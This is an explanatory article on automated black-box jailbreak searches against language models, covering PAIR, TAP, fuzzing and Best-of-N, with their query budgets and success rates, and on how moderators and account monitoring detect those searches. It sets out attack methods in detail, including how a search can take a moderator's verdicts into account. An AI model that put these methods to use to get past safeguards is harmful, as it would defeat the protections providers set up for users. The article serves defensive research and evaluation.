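# Black-box jailbreak searches on large language models and how content moderation intercepts them

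## What is a black-box jailbreak attack, and what stands in its way?

A black-box jailbreak attack is an attempt to get forbidden output from a large language model by someone who can send the model text and read its replies but cannot see inside it. The attacker writes a prompt, reads the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. Software can run this loop without anyone reading each attempt. Companies that offer models to the public put their own software between the attacker and the model, and it can often recognise what the attacker is asking for. Whether the attack succeeds then depends largely on how many tries it needs and how many of them the provider notices.

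### Safety training and its gaps

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. That text includes abuse, insecure code and instructions for hurting people, and the model can reproduce all of these. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, known as safety training or safety alignment. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model. Each training example holds a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training makes the preferred reply more likely and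 the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model. When the prompt is harmful, the preferred reply can be a refusal.

This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but not for every way of phrasing a request. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives two reasons in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some prompts fall outside what safety training covered, but the model still understands them. Others create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe.

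A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits such a gap to make the model produce output its safety rules forbid. Formally, a model refuses a harmful prompt x, and the attacker looks for a changed prompt x′ that gets an unsafe reply from the same model. A technique that works for a wide range of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak, and it is far more useful to an attacker than a prompt that works once.

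### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can observe its internal states. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, which makes an attack much easier. The attacker can compute gradients, which show how each small change to a prompt would alter the output, or can edit the model directly. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite work in which removing a few thousand neurons disabled a model's safety behaviour while barely affecting its other abilities. A downloaded model also has no provider checking the traffic.

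An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its weights, gradients or internal states. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, because they go through the same interface that ordinary customers use. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to its words. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko still count this as black-box access, while the survey *SoK* (2025) calls it gray-box. An attacker can use these probabilities to tell that a failed prompt came close, which is usually impossible from a bare refusal.

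The model under attack is the target model, and each prompt sent to it is a query. Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from a query: a full reply, a refusal, a score or a notice that something blocked the request. A jailbreak search is an automated loop that proposes prompts, tests them on the target and uses the feedback to choose the next ones. Its query budget is the maximum number of queries it may send for one harmful request. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops a prompt on one model, perhaps an open-weight model on a private machine, and then uses it on another.

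### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a society of magicians runs a chatbot whose rules forbid explaining how any trick works. A visitor asks for the secret of a vanishing coin. Before the question reaches the chatbot's model, a moderator checks it. A moderator is a system separate from the target model that flags inputs or outputs it judges to break the rules and can block them. If the input moderator flags the question, the visitor gets a block notice and the model never processes the request. Otherwise, the model receives the question and may decline or explain the trick. An output moderator then checks the reply, which reaches the visitor only if it passes.

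Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this arrangement as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt. Reading from the inside out, the inner filter returns P unchanged if it finds nothing wrong and a block notice otherwise, the language model answers what it receives, and the outer filter treats the answer in the same way. An attack with the goal G, here the secret of the coin, succeeds only if three things hold for the same prompt:

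- the input moderator does not flag P;
- the model complies, so that its reply really does achieve G;
- the output moderator does not flag that reply.

An attack fails if the prompt gets past both moderators but the model refuses to answer. The requirements also conflict. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOUBTPROBE* that a prompt must get through the defence and still carry enough of the harmful intent to produce a harmful reply. If an attacker disguises the question so thoroughly that no moderator flags it, the model may no longer understand what is being asked. Xin and colleagues saw something similar in their tests, where some of the more advanced attacks escaped detection but became less effective.

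Real systems do not always run the steps in order. In the design that Yin and colleagues study, the model starts writing while the check on the prompt is still running, and the system holds the text back until the check finishes. If the check blocks the prompt, the attacker sees none of the text. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it can similarly hold back a reply to a user who may be breaking its policies while it runs additional checks, and that no part of the reply appears if a check fails. Anthropic, by contrast, runs classifiers (models that sort text into categories) while a reply is streaming to the user, and these can stop the reply partway through.

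A moderator can also redirect a request instead of blocking it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Moderators can even affect who gets access to a model. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

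A query is detectable if a given moderator flags it, though another moderator may let the same text through. Moderators miss some harmful queries and flag some harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries that a moderator flags. To measure both kinds of error, Xin and colleagues paired 417 harmful prompts with 417 harmless ones on the same topics. A provider can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would still block some benign or borderline uses out of caution.

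### Refusals, blocks and bans

An attacker whose prompt fails may have run into any of three different things.

| | Who or what decides | What the user receives | Effect on later queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The target model | An ordinary reply that declines the request | None outside the conversation |
| Block | A moderator | A notice, an error or a reply that breaks off | None outside the conversation, if the moderator keeps no memory |
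| Account enforcement | The provider, because of accumulated flags | A warning, a limit, a suspension or a ban | The user may lose access |

Product labels blur these distinctions. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, calls a classifier's stop signal a "refusal", although the model has not declined anything. When the model does decline, the refusal arrives as normal text. An experimenter who treats the two as the same will attribute the classifier's stops to the model's training, or the reverse.

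Account enforcement needs a record of earlier queries. A simple moderator checks each query alone and keeps no record of it. Stateful monitoring, also called batch-level monitoring, stores earlier queries and evaluates them together, so it can detect a pattern that no single query reveals. Under OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5, a customer organisation that repeatedly reached high risk thresholds would get an error and a warning email. If the requests continued past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation would lose access to the model. OpenAI can also cut off a single end user of a customer's product, provided the customer attaches a stable identifier to each end user's requests.

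An account's history can affect how readily the model refuses. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to be more conservative with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The same prompt could then get an answer on one account and a refusal on another, which complicates any search that assumes the target responds the same way on every account.

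### Counting successes

In research, a judge decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a simple rule or another language model. Like an output moderator, it classifies text as harmful or not. But whoever runs the attack also runs the judge and gives it the goal G, while the provider's moderator has to classify the text without that information.

Early judges looked for keywords and were often wrong. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, note that newer judges built on language models still produce false positives and false negatives, and that no method clearly agrees best with human judgment. A lenient judge makes an attack look stronger than it is, for example by counting a vague, useless reply as a success.

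The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply that the judge counts as harmful. Suppose a researcher has 100 forbidden requests and writes one attack prompt for each. Tested alone, the model gives harmful replies to 40 of the prompts, a success rate of 40%. When the researcher switches on the moderators, the input moderator flags 24 of those 40 prompts, which leaves 16. The output moderator then flags 10 of the 16 replies, so only 6 reach the user and the success rate falls to 6%. Xin and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations, which tested only the model, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. At least one of the filters they tried could detect nearly every technique they tested.

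When an attacker can try each request more than once, the success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per request. Suppose an attacker makes five attempts at each of ten requests and succeeds exactly once on six of them. The success rate is 12% per attempt (6 of 50) but 60% per request (6 of 10). The per-request rate is the relevant one because a search needs only one success per request, but it means little unless the query budget is reported with it.

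As a baseline, Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, with no disguise, to several models without moderators. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed later. On Vicuna, an older open-weight model, increasing the budget from 5 to 80 queries per request raised the success rate from 58% to 98%. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same change raised it only from 7% to 11%. When two attacks are tested with different budgets, any difference in their success rates is therefore partly due to the budgets.

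### Who runs these searches

Academic researchers run black-box jailbreak attacks to compare methods of attack and defence; Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences. Companies run them through red teams, groups that attack a system so that its makers can repair it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used its own automated attackers, commissioned jailbreak testing inside and outside the company, and checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Governments also have testers, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI listed among its partners in an October 2025 overview of its safety work. Malicious users run the attacks to get the forbidden output.

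A successful jailbreak can have consequences well beyond one conversation. In the summer of 2026, a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Most of these people have only black-box access, because companies keep the weights of closed models private and sell access through an interface. A company's own red team could look inside the model, but it is preparing for attacks that will mostly come from people with black-box access.

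A black-box attacker has to send every prompt to the provider's system, where the provider can log it, compare it with earlier ones and act on it. Someone with the weights of an open model can instead test a million prompts unobserved on a private machine. NIST lists such logging among the defences, along with bans and limits on the number of queries. Most of the attacker's prompts also give the provider evidence of misuse, since a jailbreak usually rearranges the harmful request without removing it.

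A moderator that caught only one in ten jailbreak queries would still flag at least one in a run of 80 with a probability above 99.9%, if its misses were independent. They probably aren't, because the prompts in a search resemble one another, and a moderator that misses one may well miss similar ones. But the attacker can only find out which prompts the target will answer by querying it, and each query gives the provider another chance to notice.

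## How does a search find a jailbreak from the model's replies alone, and how many queries does it take?

In each round of a jailbreak search, the software scores the target's replies, keeps the most promising prompts and builds the next ones from them. The search ends when the judge accepts a reply as a success or the query budget runs out. Published methods share this outline but use the replies very differently, and their budgets range from ten to ten thousand queries per harmful request.

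### The loop on a harmless target

Suppose a bot hosts a word game, and its only rule is never to say "banana". The search succeeds if a reply contains the word. The judge rates each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 10 (the word appears), with scores in between for replies that come close in meaning. In each round, the search sends two candidate prompts and continues with the one that scores higher.

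| Round | Query | What the candidate asks for | What comes back | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The forbidden word, outright | A refusal | 1 | Drop |
| 1 | 2 | A yellow fruit | A lemon | 3 | Keep |
| 2 | 3 | Several yellow fruits | A lemon, a pineapple and a quince | 3 | Drop |
| 2 | 4 | A long yellow fruit that people peel | A description of the fruit, without its name | 6 | Keep |
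| 3 | 5 | The colour of that long fruit when ripe | Yellow with brown spots | 5 | Drop |
| 3 | 6 | A bread recipe that uses up the long fruit | A recipe that begins with three ripe bananas | 10 | Stop |

The search succeeds on its sixth query without knowledge of how the bot works. Query 2 fails like query 1, but it scores higher, which is a reason to continue with fruit.

The search depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. It would have stopped with a useless prompt if the judge had counted the description in query 4 as a success, and it would have kept sending queries after finding a working prompt if the judge had missed the plural "bananas" in query 6.

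### Revision by an attacking model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method that uses a second language model to write the candidates, which a person could do in the banana game. This attacking model writes a candidate, the target replies, and a judge marks the reply as a jailbreak or not. After a failure, the attacking model receives the candidate, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and revises the candidate. It works from the full history of the search, while the target receives each candidate in a new conversation.

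A search can revise one candidate prompt many times or start many separate chains of revisions. Chao and colleagues found that most successes came on the first or second query of a chain. Further revisions helped less and less, and in chains of more than 50 queries the attacking model tended to get stuck repeating itself. The team settled on 30 chains of at most three queries each, for a maximum of 90 queries per harmful request.

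In tests on 100 requests, with no moderator added to the target during the search, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, an open-weight model, and used an average of 10 queries per success. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 48% and used about 24 queries per success. It succeeded on only 3% against an early Claude model and on none against Claude 2. A white-box attack run for comparison, which follows the target's gradients, used about 256,000 queries per request.

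PAIR's average query counts leave out failed searches. A failed search runs to its limit of 90 queries, so on GPT-4 the 48 successes and 52 failures add up to about 5,800 queries, or roughly 120 per jailbreak found. On the early Claude model, with three successes in 100 requests, the same calculation gives about 2,900 per jailbreak. The provider receives the failed queries too, so these larger figures are a better guide to how much evidence an attacker leaves.

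The number of queries also depends on which model writes the candidate prompts. Against Vicuna, PAIR needed 10 queries per success when Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote them, but almost 29 when GPT-3.5 did. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it.

The judge's errors also added some queries. The team chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge because it rarely mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak. But in a check against human annotators, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. When the judge misses one during a search, the search continues even though it has already found a prompt that works.

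### Tree search with pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's separate chains into a branching tree. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), adds an evaluator, a third model that assesses both candidates and replies. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacking model writes four variations of every surviving candidate.
2. The evaluator discards variations that no longer ask for the original information.
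3. The search sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If nothing scores 10, the ten highest-scoring candidates go into the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

The second step saves queries because it removes off-topic candidates before they are sent to the target. In the banana game, it would remove a candidate that had drifted into asking about yellow cars. The bot would answer that question, but its answer could never contain the word.

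On 50 harmful requests, TAP succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-4 with an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded 60% of the time with an average of 40. TAP reached 94% against GPT-4o with an average of 16 queries, but only 60% against Claude 3 Opus with an average of 116. These averages must include failed searches, unlike those in the PAIR paper, because Mehrotra and colleagues list an average of 60 queries for PAIR on a Llama 2 model that it never jailbroke.

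The team removed one part of the method at a time to measure what each contributed, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, the average rose to 55 queries and success fell to 72%, probably because off-topic prompts took up places among the ten candidates the search kept. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the team repeated each search 40 times to make up for its smaller size.

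Replacing the evaluator hurt the attack most. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of GPT-4, the success rate fell from 84% to 4%, and searches averaged only 4.4 queries. The weaker evaluator often marked failed replies as successful jailbreaks, which ended the search early. A low query count can therefore result from a poor evaluator as well as from an efficient attack.

The main tests had no moderator. In separate runs, Llama Guard checked the target's replies during the search and replaced any it flagged with a refusal. Against GPT-4o, TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests, but the average number of queries rose from 16 to 50. Against GPT-4, the number of queries hardly changed, but success fell from 90% to 84%. Llama Guard judged each exchange separately, and repeated flags had no consequences for the attacker.

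### Mutation and fuzzing

In software testing, a fuzzer feeds a program many slightly altered inputs, keeps those that cause interesting behaviour, and alters them again. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) applied this method to jailbreaks, with a system modelled on the software fuzzer AFL. It starts from human-written jailbreak templates, mutates them automatically and tests the results on the target model.

A simple fuzzer uses the target's replies to choose which candidates to keep, but not to decide how to change them. It may swap some words or combine parts of two candidates. Many of these changes don't affect whether the target refuses, but testing each one still uses a query.

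Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, reduced this waste by running part of the search on the attacker's own machine. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, uses a local open-weight model to estimate which parts of a prompt contribute most to a refusal and how likely each candidate is to be refused. It then concentrates its changes on those parts and creates more variations of the promising candidates. The estimates require no queries to the target, and they are useful because models tend to refuse the same things. When the team ranked prompts by each model's tendency to refuse them, the rankings of most pairs of models were closely correlated, often at around 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

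Against Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model from Google, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate within 18 queries per request. The best competing method needed 62. The differences were also large on commercial models with a budget of 25 queries:

| Target | TriageFuzz | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 74% | 58% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 61.5% | 52% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5% | 28% | 24.5% | 3% |

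Chen and colleagues added no moderator in these runs and tested filters separately. They used a separate classifier, MD-Judge, to identify successful attacks. The commercial targets were old by the time the paper appeared in March 2026, so the table is better evidence about the methods' relative efficiency than about current products.

### Resampling without learning

The simplest search chooses each attempt independently of earlier replies. In Best-of-N, introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the attacker repeatedly sends the same request with small random changes to its surface form that leave it readable. A classifier checks each reply, and the search stops at the first success or after N attempts. The researchers also reviewed apparent successes by hand.

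The method works because a model's output is partly random and because small changes to a prompt can tip the model from refusing to answering. Resending an unaltered request is much less effective, as Luo and Han's baseline on GPT-4o showed. In Hughes and colleagues' tests with 500 attempts on text, the random changes multiplied the success rate by between 3.5 and 22, depending on the model. Prompts that had worked once produced harmful replies only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, when the team sent them again at the ordinary randomness setting.

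Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of 159 harmful requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Most of the successes came within the first 100 attempts, when the rates were already 50% and 41%. These results are dated, since both companies have replaced those models several times. The team switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same.

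Success rose with the number of attempts in a regular way, which the team described with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants that differ between models. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. Each tenfold increase in N divides the left side by the same factor.

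Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two published success rates, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, give a rough estimate of the curve, with a at about 3.2 and b at about 0.28 (using natural logarithms). This curve implies success rates of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. Hughes and colleagues fitted their own curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text prompts, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

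This regularity is surprising at first. Suppose a single attempt at one request succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues checked this on Hughes and colleagues' data and found that each request does follow the exponential curve. The power law appears only in the average over many requests, because some requests are far harder than others. Three made-up requests are enough to show the effect:

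| Chance of success per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average of the three | 55% | 70% | 88% |

The easy requests are jailbroken almost immediately, and after that the average depends on the hard one. When requests span a whole range of difficulties, there are always harder ones left to jailbreak. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with a very small p is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the data, did not follow a power law. Best-of-N had jailbroken it on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

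The average curve is therefore not a reliable forecast of how many attempts an attacker will need for one particular request. A few dozen may be enough for an easy request, but 10,000 may not be enough for one of the hardest, and each of those attempts contains the same recognisable request.

An attacker can reduce the number of attempts by making each one more likely to succeed. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another jailbreak technique on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they needed 274 attempts per request to reach a success rate of 74%, compared with about 6,000 for Best-of-N alone.

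### Why richer feedback saves queries

If the search in the banana game had received only one bit per query, whether the word appeared or not, all five failures would have looked the same, and it would have had no reason to prefer the lemon to the refusal. Scores from 1 to 10 rank the failures. The written replies contain even more information. For example, the reply to query 4 shows that the bot will discuss the fruit as long as nobody asks for its name, and a language model can use that to write the next candidate.

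Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put this relationship into a formula. They call what the attacker sees after a query Z, and the property the attacker wants to find out T, for example whether an attack succeeds. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures, in bits, how much one reply reduces uncertainty about T on average. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, the number of queries must be at least about

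log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is about 6.6, so a search needs about 660 queries with a signal that provides 0.01 bits per query, or about 66 with one that provides 0.1 bits.

The formula is more convincing as a scaling rule than as a strict minimum. If a signal fully revealed a yes-or-no property, it would carry at most one bit and one query would be enough, but the formula would still give a minimum of seven.

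Experiments on seven models supported this scaling. Kaneko and Baldwin ran jailbreaks, attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions and attempts to recover knowledge that developers had removed. An attacker who saw only the text of the answer needed about 1,000 queries. Seeing the word probabilities as well reduced this to about 100, and seeing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Searches that adapted to the replies followed the predicted relationship closely, but methods that only sent paraphrases did not, because they ignored the extra information.

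These totals are for particular attacks and success targets, and don't apply to every search. TAP, for example, often succeeded within 30 queries using only the text of the replies. Attacks that could also see word probabilities needed about a tenth as many queries as those that saw only text, which is useful for a provider to know when deciding what to show its users.

A numerical score is less useful when the search also has the text. The attacker's own judge computes the score from the target's reply, so the score adds no information about the target that isn't already in the reply. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's ten-point scale with a yes or no, success on GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request out of 50, with about the same number of queries. The attacking model could still read the failed replies, which is also why PAIR works with a yes-or-no verdict.

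A score can still help by showing what is wrong with a reply. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search built around Jev, an evaluation model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing out a verdict. Jev estimates the probability that the reply engages with the request and rates how specific the reply is, and the search multiplies the two. For example, a reply that politely agrees but gives little substance might have a 0.9 probability of engagement and a specificity of only 0.2, for a low score of 0.18.

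Jev also rates relevance and completeness. If the score has improved and the target is engaging with the request, the search tries to improve specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise it changes strategy, and once it has tried all its strategies, it restarts from the best attempt so far.

These searches depend on differences between failed attempts. If a moderator blocks every candidate and returns the same notice each time, a judge gives them all the lowest score. TAP then keeps ten candidates at random, because it breaks ties arbitrarily. PAIR's attacking model can write another assessment, but it has no evidence about which of its changes brought it closer to success. Restarting from the best attempt doesn't help either, because no attempt is better than the others.

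The amount of information in a blocked-or-not notice depends on how often candidates get through. If half do, the notice carries one bit. If one in a hundred does, it carries 0.08 bits on average, and if none does, it carries nothing. The attacker can then only guess, which takes 1,000 queries on average if one candidate in 1,000 works. Best-of-N also works by guessing, but it is designed not to use information from failed attempts. Researchers developed the boundary-point attack of 2026 for cases where the attacker gets only a single blocked-or-not bit.

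A refusal can be just as uninformative if it always has the same wording. But the target's replies often include a reason for refusing, a safer alternative or a partial answer, and an attacking model can use any of these to revise its prompt.

### Query counts in 2026

Tan and colleagues published the lowest query budget, 10 per request, in October 2026. Their search succeeded on an average of 89.8% of requests across five open-weight models and two sets of 100 requests. On AdvBench, the more widely used set, it succeeded on 84.4%, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR under the same limit. The team applied filters only after the search, to the finished prompts or the replies they produced.

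All five models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and date from 2023 or 2024. The team also tested newer commercial models on AdvBench. The search succeeded on 78% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini and 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5. The team did not test any company's largest models.

Larger query budgets helped most where the search succeeded less often. Going from 10 to 40 queries raised the average success rate on the open-weight models only from 84.4% to 86.8%, while going from 5 to 40 queries raised success against Claude Haiku 5.5 from 14% to 31%. A figure of 10 queries therefore applies to an easy target. Most of the query traffic comes from requests that the first few queries fail to jailbreak.

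The ten-query budget also leaves the search little chance to learn from feedback. It runs six threads in parallel, so if they take turns, none gets more than two queries. Much of the success must come from a thread's first candidate or its first revision, as Chao and colleagues had already found with PAIR. Good opening strategies may contribute as much to the advantage over TAP as the detailed feedback does.

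The main results look like this side by side:

| Method | Source | Success rate | Queries per request | Moderator during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Chao and colleagues | 48% on GPT-4 | 24 on average when successful, limit of 90 | None added |
| TAP | Mehrotra and colleagues | 90% on GPT-4 | 29 on average, failures included | None in the main runs, Llama Guard in separate ones |
| Best-of-N | Hughes and colleagues | 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Limit of 10,000 | None added, Gemini's optional filter off |
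| TriageFuzz | Chen and colleagues | 84% on GPT-4o | Limit of 25 | None added in the main runs |
| Jev-guided search | Tan and colleagues | 89.8% on five open-weight models | Limit of 10 | None |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because they involve different targets, requests and judges, and some give an average where others give a limit. For example, Chao and colleagues reported a 48% success rate for PAIR on one version of GPT-4, and Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60% on another. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, got 85% from PAIR on a third version, with an average of 3.5 attempts.

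Takemoto's questions explain part of the gap. They covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy ruled out at the time, including political lobbying and legal advice, but the models answered questions on some of these anyway. Asking GPT-4 each question up to 25 times, without any attack, produced answers to 47% of them. The rate was 100% for political lobbying and 0% for illegal activity.

Attempt counts can understate the number of queries. Takemoto's method averaged 3.1 attempts on GPT-4, but each attempt takes two queries because the method also uses the target model to rewrite the question. The provider can inspect both queries.

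Chen and colleagues give a reason to keep query budgets small: repeated failures can get an account suspended. But their budget counts every failed query equally, whether or not a moderator would have flagged it. For a real attacker, a flagged query can raise the risk of suspension much more than an unflagged one, so 25 queries could carry little risk or could get the account suspended before the search finishes.

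## Why can a moderator recognise the queries a search sends?

A jailbreak search gives the provider four kinds of evidence. Its queries usually still contain a recognisable harmful request, the model refuses most of them, they resemble one another, and the successful ones produce harmful replies. The provider needs stateful monitoring to use the refusals and the similarity between queries.

### What a search leaves behind

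A moderator can recognise the harmful request in a search's queries because the target has to understand it and the judge scores the answer against the original goal. TAP discards off-topic candidates for the same reason. In the banana game, all six queries, including the one that worked, asked for the forbidden word or described a fruit.

Most candidates also fail. PAIR, for example, sent GPT-4 roughly 120 queries for every jailbreak it found. Ordinary users get refusals too, but rarely dozens in a row about the same thing. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2025) names repeated rejections as a pattern providers can use to detect malicious intent.

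Successive candidate prompts resemble one another because the search builds new ones from old ones or, in Best-of-N, keeps altering the same request. A provider that groups similar queries can notice this pattern.

Finally, a successful search ends with harmful text in the reply. The attacker needs that reply to be readable and useful, so an output moderator can often ignore the prompt's disguise. Xin and colleagues measured this with an attack called CodeChameleon on GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 1% of the prompts but 53% of the replies. The judge had counted 54% of the replies as successful jailbreaks.

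### Why beating the model doesn't beat the moderator

A search keeps the prompts that the target model answers. It doesn't use the moderator's verdict unless the attacker includes it, so the prompts it keeps are not especially likely to get past the moderator.

Suppose the word-game bot gets a moderator that flags any query about fruit. The moderator would flag all six queries in the banana search. Nothing in the search steered queries away from fruit, and candidates scored higher as they got closer to the subject.

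If the verdicts of the model and the moderator were unrelated, a moderator that flags 70% of all candidates would also flag 70% of those that succeed against the model. One test by Xin and colleagues came close to this. In the version of their study presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, they ran TAP against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. TAP succeeded on 97.6% of requests with no moderator and on 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation service in place, so the moderator stopped about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. When the search took the moderator's verdict into account, success rose to 88.3%, but the search needed 68% more rounds on average.

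A model and a moderator may have learned from similar examples of harm, so a disguise that works on one might also work on the other. But what makes a prompt work on the model can also make it easier for the moderator to detect. Meta's *Model Card* for Prompt Guard, a small classifier that detects attacks on language models, notes that complex prompts that get past a model's safety training tend to be easier for the classifier to detect.

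Xin and colleagues' results for DrAttack, an attack meant to hide the request, support the same conclusion. Out of every 100 DrAttack prompts sent to Mistral-7B, 67 succeeded and 33 failed. Llama Guard flagged 52 of the successes (78%) but only 14 of the failures (42%). A likely explanation is that some failed prompts hid the request so well that Mistral-7B couldn't identify it.

### Counting flagged queries

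Mu and colleagues measure the detectability of an attack with two averages:

Q = total queries / number of harmful requests

Q! = flagged queries / number of harmful requests

The exclamation mark is part of the name and doesn't stand for a factorial. Both averages include failed searches.

The team used these measures to compare PAIR with their own attack, which produces far fewer flagged queries. They ran PAIR against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 harmful requests, with 60 chains of at most three queries each. It succeeded on 84% of the requests, with Q at 140.4 and Q! at 27.4, so the detector flagged about one query in five. Over the whole experiment, that comes to roughly 7,000 queries and 1,370 flags for 42 successes, or about 33 flags per successful jailbreak.

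An average of 140 queries is far above Chao and colleagues' figures for PAIR, but those figures exclude failed searches and come from runs with half as many chains. The order of the queries may also contribute to the difference. If all 60 chains advance together, the first round takes 60 queries, even if one chain succeeds on its first query.

The detector was Prompt-Guard-86M, the first version of Prompt Guard, released by Meta in July 2024. Its main network has about 86 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in Mistral-7B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it detects direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Direct jailbreaks try to override a model's safety training or its developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injections are instructions placed in outside material, such as a web page, that the model follows as if the user had written them. Mu and colleagues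 counted a query as flagged only if Prompt Guard labelled it a jailbreak.

Prompt Guard's jailbreak label depends more on an attack's wording than on its subject. Someone who asks a forbidden question plainly isn't trying to override anything, so Prompt Guard may label the question benign. PAIR's 27.4 flagged queries therefore show how often Prompt Guard classified its candidates as jailbreaks, not how often a moderator could have recognised the harmful request in them.

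Q! also leaves out the replies. In this experiment, Mu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which can also serve as a moderator, to decide which replies counted as harmful. A provider that ran it on the replies with the same settings would have blocked every success in the 84%.

The measures also use only the text of the queries. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers leave other traces, such as IP addresses and the timing of their requests, but they exclude these to keep the problem simple.

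### Ten attacks against six moderators

Xin and colleagues ran the broader test. They collected harmful prompts from five existing datasets and removed near-duplicates, leaving the 417 in ten categories that they paired with harmless prompts. They then tested ten attacks on seven target models, five open-weight and two from OpenAI, although not every attack ran on every model. The attacks included PAIR, TAP and others that optimised a prompt automatically, disguised the request, presented it as a programming task or escalated gradually over a conversation. GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded.

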